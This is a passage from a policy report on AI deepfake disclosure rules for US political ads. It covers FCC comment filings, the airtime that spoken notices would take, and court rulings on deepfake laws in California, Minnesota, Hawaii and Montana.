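The Institute argued that AI notices would add to the statements federal law already requires, leaving less of a 30-second radio ad for the message. It gave no figures, but the table estimates the speaking time from the wording it quoted. The estimate assumes a rate of 150 words a minute, an ordinary conversational pace, and an outside group with a three-word name and a web address that takes five words to say.

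| Statement | Words | Seconds | Share of a 30-second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | 13 | 5.2 | 17% |
| "Paid for by" statement | 30 | 12.0 | 40% |
| Both | 43 | 17.2 | 57% |

The "paid for by" statement is long because the group must name itself twice, give its address, say that no candidate authorised the ad and accept responsibility for the content. A fast announcer, at 200 words a minute, would take about 13 seconds to read this statement and the AI notice, or 43 percent of a 30-second ad. The FCC wanted the AI notice read at an understandable speed, which limits how much an advertiser could rush it. A candidate's own approval line is shorter. For example, "I am Jane Smith, a candidate for Congress, and I approve this message" has 13 words, the same as the AI notice.

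The burden on radio is real, but it may not fall on the advertiser. The FCC would have let a station read the notice before the ad. The advertiser would then keep all 30 seconds, and the station would lose time it could have sold, giving it a financial reason to put the notice inside the ad instead. The FCC asked for comments on the cost of this lost airtime. It also asked about the burden of two disclosures in one candidate ad, but did not estimate that burden. On television, a written notice would take no speaking time.

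The Institute also complained that the FCC had studied the costs for small broadcasters but ignored small campaigns, many of them run by volunteers. It noted that the United States has nearly 520,000 elected officials. Most people running for the smallest offices probably never buy radio or television time, so this figure greatly overstates how many candidates the rule would affect. Those who do would have to work out whether their ads needed the notice and might have to answer opponents' complaints. FIRE also worried about opponents manipulating the complaint process.

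### Would the notice help viewers?

Public Citizen told the FCC that clear notices could largely cure the harm of deepfakes, because people who know a recording is artificial can judge it accordingly. It wanted the notice at the start of an ad, since one at the end is easier to miss.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group, supported disclosure but thought the FCC's notice was too vague to help. Fergusson (2024) pointed out in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* that the same notice would accompany an AI-generated jingle and a deepfake of an opponent. Listeners would know that something in the ad was artificial but not what. They might doubt a true statement, or believe a fake one because they thought the notice referred to something else.

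The Talarico ad shows the problem. The AI figure read out what were apparently Talarico's real tweets, then added approving remarks such as "so true". The small "AI Generated" label in the corner was accurate, but it did not distinguish the tweets from the invented remarks.

EPIC wanted stations to ask how an ad used AI and to say so on air. Its sample notice would tell the audience that the ad contained "audiovisual depictions of a political candidate" generated by AI. This notice would be more useful to voters and would lead them to distrust fewer honest ads, but its 19 words take 7.6 seconds to read at 150 words a minute, a quarter of a 30-second ad. A more informative label therefore strengthens the Institute's complaint about time.

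EPIC also wanted stations to ask about any watermarks (hidden or visible marks that identify AI content) and record them in their political files. It urged the FCC to restrict broadcasts of AI content that a station knows to be deceptive, but such a restriction would be hard to apply to candidates' ads, which stations may not censor.

### What became of the proposal

On 7 October 2024, Carr said he saw no way for the FCC to finish the rule before the election, while Rosenworcel's office said it would continue (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*). Donald Trump won the election and chose Carr to lead the FCC from January 2025. Broadcast Law Blog confirmed in March 2026 that the FCC's effort had not led to national rules.

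In December 2025, Carr said the FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). His announcement followed an executive order by Trump against state AI regulation. *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (Nevada Broadcasters Association, 2025) explained that the order could also affect state laws on political ads. The Institute's reading of section 303(r) would be an obstacle to a federal standard too, because the FCC would again have to find a provision that gives it power over AI disclosure.

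In October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

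## What does it say about laws passed by legislatures, and how have courts ruled on them?

The Institute told both federal agencies that any decision about AI in political ads belonged to Congress. It has no known public position on any particular deepfake law or bill, and is not known to have filed an amicus brief in a deepfake case. The lawsuits challenging these laws came from a satirist, a satirical website, a state legislator, two internet platforms and a Montana political committee, so their arguments are not the Institute's. Federal judges have ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, but the first challenge to Minnesota's law has not stopped its enforcement.

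### What the Institute has said

The Institute comes closest to addressing legislation in its FCC filing. Smith (2024) wrote in *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking*, "Reasonable people may disagree about what, if anything, should be done," and added that Congress should consider the question "in the first instance". In this statement, Smith accepts that Congress may debate a law but does not support one or mention the states.

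Much of what the Institute told the agencies does not apply to legislatures, because their powers do not come from a statute. A state does not need Congress's permission to regulate its own elections. The Institute's First Amendment objections still apply, but their strength depends on each law's wording. A law limited to realistic recordings of things a candidate never said or did would avoid most of the problems the Institute found with the FCC's phrase "computational technology".

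The Institute for Free Speech's other cases give some idea of how it might approach a deepfake law. Its podcast of courtroom arguments, *Free Speech Arguments*, covered no deepfake case in the 24 episodes from early 2025 to April 2026, but two of the cases are relevant. In Texas, the Institute wants to represent a city councilman and a political committee who object to a notice that state law requires on political signs. The Texas Ethics Commission treats free legal work for them as an illegal corporate contribution, so the Institute sued the commission first. The case shows that the Institute is willing to fight government-written notices required by statute as well as those required by agency rule. But the Texas notice is about where people may put up signs, while an AI label tells voters something about the ad itself.

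The other case concerns Arizona's Proposition 211, a donor disclosure law. In an amicus brief, the Institute called exacting scrutiny, the usual test for campaign disclosure, "a high bar in theory" that often depends on what a judge finds reasonable. It asked the Arizona Supreme Court to apply the state constitution's stronger protection for speech instead. Most state deepfake laws require disclosure, so the Institute would probably want courts to judge AI label requirements by a stricter test than the one they use for "paid for by" lines.

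Other groups have been more specific about bills in Congress. In May 2024 TechFreedom, a technology think tank, sent senators a coalition letter against a bill to ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates. TechFreedom's *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) called the bill a "sweeping, content-based prohibition of core political speech". The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill the next day, but the full Senate never passed it.

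### What the courts have decided

California and Texas passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019, according to the Kansas Press Association, but the main lawsuits began in September 2024. Not all the rulings decide whether a law violates the First Amendment.

| Law | Result | Main ground | Free speech ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who share deepfakes | Struck down, August 2025 | Not the least restrictive means; too vague | Yes |
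| California AB 2655, on large platforms | Blocked, August 2025 | Conflict with a federal law on internet platforms | No |
| Minnesota's criminal ban | Preliminary injunction refused, February 2026 | Standing, for the satirist | No |
| Hawaii's ban on unlabelled deepfakes | State lost | First Amendment | Yes |
| Montana's label law | Blocked for the plaintiffs only, September 2026 | Probably violates the First Amendment | Preliminary |

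### California's two laws

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a fake campaign ad in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire" (CalMatters, 2025). Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without that label, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to outlaw such videos.

Newsom signed two bills on 17 September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the nonprofit law firm that represents him. The conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom sued on behalf of The Babylon Bee, a satirical website. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble also sued, and the court combined all of these cases with Kohls's, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

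AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive, digitally altered content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. The ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases lasted until 60 days after it. It applied only to people who acted with malice, which the law defined much like actual malice in defamation cases. Recipients of the content, candidates and election officials could sue.

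The malice requirement protects people who share a fake by honest mistake, but not those who share one to expose it, because they know it is fake. Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, warned that the law could punish people for criticising a deepfake or pointing out that it was false.

Satirists could avoid the ban only by labelling their work as satire or parody. In a video, the label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen. A label that size would have filled nearly the whole screen in Kohls's video.

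Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 with a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while a case continues. He acknowledged that deepfakes pose significant risks but wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He let the requirement for a spoken disclosure in audio-only content stand because he did not think it unduly burdensome. That is awkward for the Institute, whose most concrete complaint at the FCC was about the time a spoken notice takes, although Mendez was not considering a 30-second radio ad that already had to carry a long "paid for by" statement.

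In his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025, Mendez struck down the whole law, including the audio requirement. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting free and fair elections from deepfakes, but found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker and was not the least restrictive way to serve that interest. He also rejected the idea that the law fell under the First Amendment's exception for fraud, because treating every political falsehood as fraud would remove most of the protection that false political statements now have.

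Mendez also ruled against the satire label. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he wrote that AB 2839 both censored and compelled speech. He also held the law unconstitutionally vague. It depended partly on whether content was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, a standard similar to the word "damaging", which the Institute had criticised at the FEC.

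AB 2655 required large online platforms to block some deceptive election content, label other content and respond to users' complaints. FIRE objected that platforms would have to block material that was not defamatory (Terr, in *FIRE statement on California’s Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*). The state agreed to pause enforcement because California had no state election until the 2026 primary, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Law.com* extract.

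Mendez ruled against AB 2655 under Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Platforms could have been sued under AB 2655 for leaving up a user's deepfake, and Section 230 overrides such state laws. Because Mendez did not decide the free speech claims against AB 2655, the ruling gives little help to someone who creates a deepfake, and Congress could change the result by amending Section 230.

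The dispute over AB 2655 then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In March 2026 the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian law firm, asked the court to apply strict scrutiny. The judges could decide the case on Section 230 alone, but if they rule on the First Amendment question, their ruling will also bind federal trial courts in Hawaii and Montana.

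### Minnesota and the problem of parody

Minnesota's prohibition, as enacted in 2023, made it a crime to distribute a deepfake if several conditions were met:

- The person knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake.
- They distributed it within 90 days before an election.
- The person depicted had not consented.
- They intended to injure a candidate or influence the election's result.

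The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes this text from the appeals court's opinion. In 2024 the legislature replaced the "reasonably should know" standard with reckless disregard, which is harder to prove, and changed the time limits. A first offence usually carries up to 90 days in jail. The five-year maximum that opponents cite applies to people with a recent conviction under the same law.

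Kohls sued again on 27 September 2024, this time with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared one of his videos. The law they challenged covers only content so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the depicted speech or conduct really happened. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) omits this crucial limit when it describes the law as a ban on sharing AI content intended to influence elections.

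Kohls was denied an injunction because of that limit. To have standing, he had to show that the law credibly threatened him. Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in January 2025 that the law does not apply to clearly unbelievable content such as the parody Kohls makes, according to States United's *Kohls v. Ellison*. States United, a nonprofit, represents Minnesota in the appeal without charge. Franson was denied an injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to sue, which suggested to the judge that she did not urgently need protection.

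The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, also refused an injunction on 9 February 2026. It held that Kohls could not sue because his parodies are not deepfakes under the law, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Southeastern Legal Foundation, which supports the plaintiffs. The foundation states that the court reached a similar conclusion about Franson, but The Volokh Conspiracy reported in its headline that the challenge "Goes On", which fits better with a ruling about delay. Neither account suggests that the court upheld the law under the First Amendment.

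In March the plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. They complained that the decision added to "growing confusion" over First Amendment principles, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's extract from *Just the News* (2026). They also pointed out that the law has no written exemption for parody. Kohls has some reason to worry, because state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state criminal law. A local prosecutor could still argue that a particular joke was realistic enough for the law to cover it.

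He had been in a stronger position to sue over California's law because it expressly required satirists to use a label and the governor had singled out his video. A law that exempts satire more broadly is therefore harder for satirists to challenge, even if they still fear prosecution.

A written exemption does not remove the problem entirely. Reason Foundation's *Maryland’s proposed deepfake criminalization threatens the First Amendment* argued that the parody exception in a Maryland bill would let the state judge a creator's intent and prosecute on that basis. This is a real risk if a joke is subtle or someone reposts it without its original title, as Musk did with the Harris video. Minnesota's test for realism depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe, regardless of whether the creator meant to be funny.

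X Corp. filed its own suit against Minnesota's law in April 2025, relying on both the First Amendment and Section 230. Its case does not depend on whether Kohls's videos are parodies, because X carries posts from millions of other people, some of whom may share realistic fakes.

### Hawaii and the Montana mailers

From February of an election year until election day, Hawaii's 2024 law banned recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The law allowed such media if it carried a disclaimer, but the state still lost when The Babylon Bee challenged the law in court.

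The Montana case matters more for the many states that rely on labels. Montana's deepfake law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The case began with mailers that used AI to show candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins. A political action committee was accused of breaking the new law, and Judge Susan Watters ruled in its favour, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

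The mailers illustrate strict scrutiny. A court first asks whether the law depends on the content of the speech. Montana's law did, because its labeling requirement depended on whether an AI image would injure a candidate.

The state then needs a compelling interest. A voter might mistake an image for a real photograph and wrongly believe that a candidate wore a particular pin. Preventing this is a serious aim, and Mendez had accepted a similar aim in California.

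Narrow tailoring is the hardest requirement for Montana to meet. Suppose the same committee had used AI to show its favourite candidate meeting veterans he had never met. This image would deceive voters just as much, but it would need no label because it would not injure anyone's candidacy. This omission suggests the law protects candidates from attack more than it protects voters from deception. Watters based the ruling partly on the law's focus on injury to candidates.

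The mailers may also have been a comment on the candidates' politics. A reader who took the pins as a visual exaggeration of the candidates' views on gender would not be misled about much. A defamation suit would be a poor substitute for the label. Many people see nothing shameful in a pride flag, so a court might find no damage to the candidate's reputation.

Montana could answer part of the judge's objection by requiring labels on flattering deepfakes too. But the law would then cover more speech, which would strengthen the Institute's general complaint about the burden on campaigns. A narrower law could require labels only on realistic images of specific events that never happened, whether the images help or hurt the candidate.

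The order protects only the plaintiffs, so Montana can still enforce its law against everyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges should generally not block a policy for people outside the case. Other Montana groups may have to bring their own suits, which is expensive for the small campaigns the Institute worries about.

### Does counterspeech work in time?

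The rulings depend heavily on counterspeech, because a law fails strict scrutiny if answering a deepfake would protect voters just as well as banning it. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals. According to the leading opinion, other people could expose such lies, and the government could publish a list of medal winners.

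In January 2025, John Coleman of FIRE told Vermont legislators that Mendez's first California ruling was based on the same point. Coleman (2025) also cited news reports that AI had not disrupted elections as people had feared. The Liberty Justice Center argued more broadly to the Ninth Circuit that counterspeech "remains a viable and effective remedy".

California's supporters disagree. EPIC filed a brief defending AB 2839 (EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025)). The brief treats counterspeech as insufficient, according to the Harvard clinic that represented EPIC (Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025)). The Campaign Legal Center also filed a brief for the state, and stresses on its *Kohls v. Bonta* page (2025) that AB 2839 prohibited only deceptive deepfakes and required disclaimers on other synthetic media,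 such as AI satire. That was a real attempt to limit the ban, but the disclaimer requirement created the compelled speech problem.

The comparison with medals supports the states. Anyone can check a boast about a medal against a list, and the timing usually does not matter, but a correction to an election deepfake is of little use after people have voted.

A correction can sometimes come quickly. New Hampshire's attorney general publicly warned about the fake Biden robocalls the day after voters received them, a day before the primary. But Biden was the president, and national reporters covered the story immediately. A candidate for a state legislature may have to pay for a mailer to correct a deceptive one, with no guarantee that the same voters will read it.

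Minnesota tried to support its law with expert evidence on how deepfakes mislead people. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had used AI to help prepare his statement, and it cited articles that did not exist. Provinzino refused to consider the statement. The mistake deprived the state of evidence on one of the main factual questions in the case, though it does not show that counterspeech works.

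AB 2655 gave platforms up to 72 hours after a complaint to remove a deepfake, so one posted two days before an election could lawfully have stayed up until the polls closed. A lawsuit under AB 2839 might not have produced an order any sooner. Like the proposed FEC rule, these laws would have had to rely mainly on deterrence in the last days of a campaign. The states therefore need evidence that penalties deter people who make convincing fakes without also deterring satirists such as Kohls.
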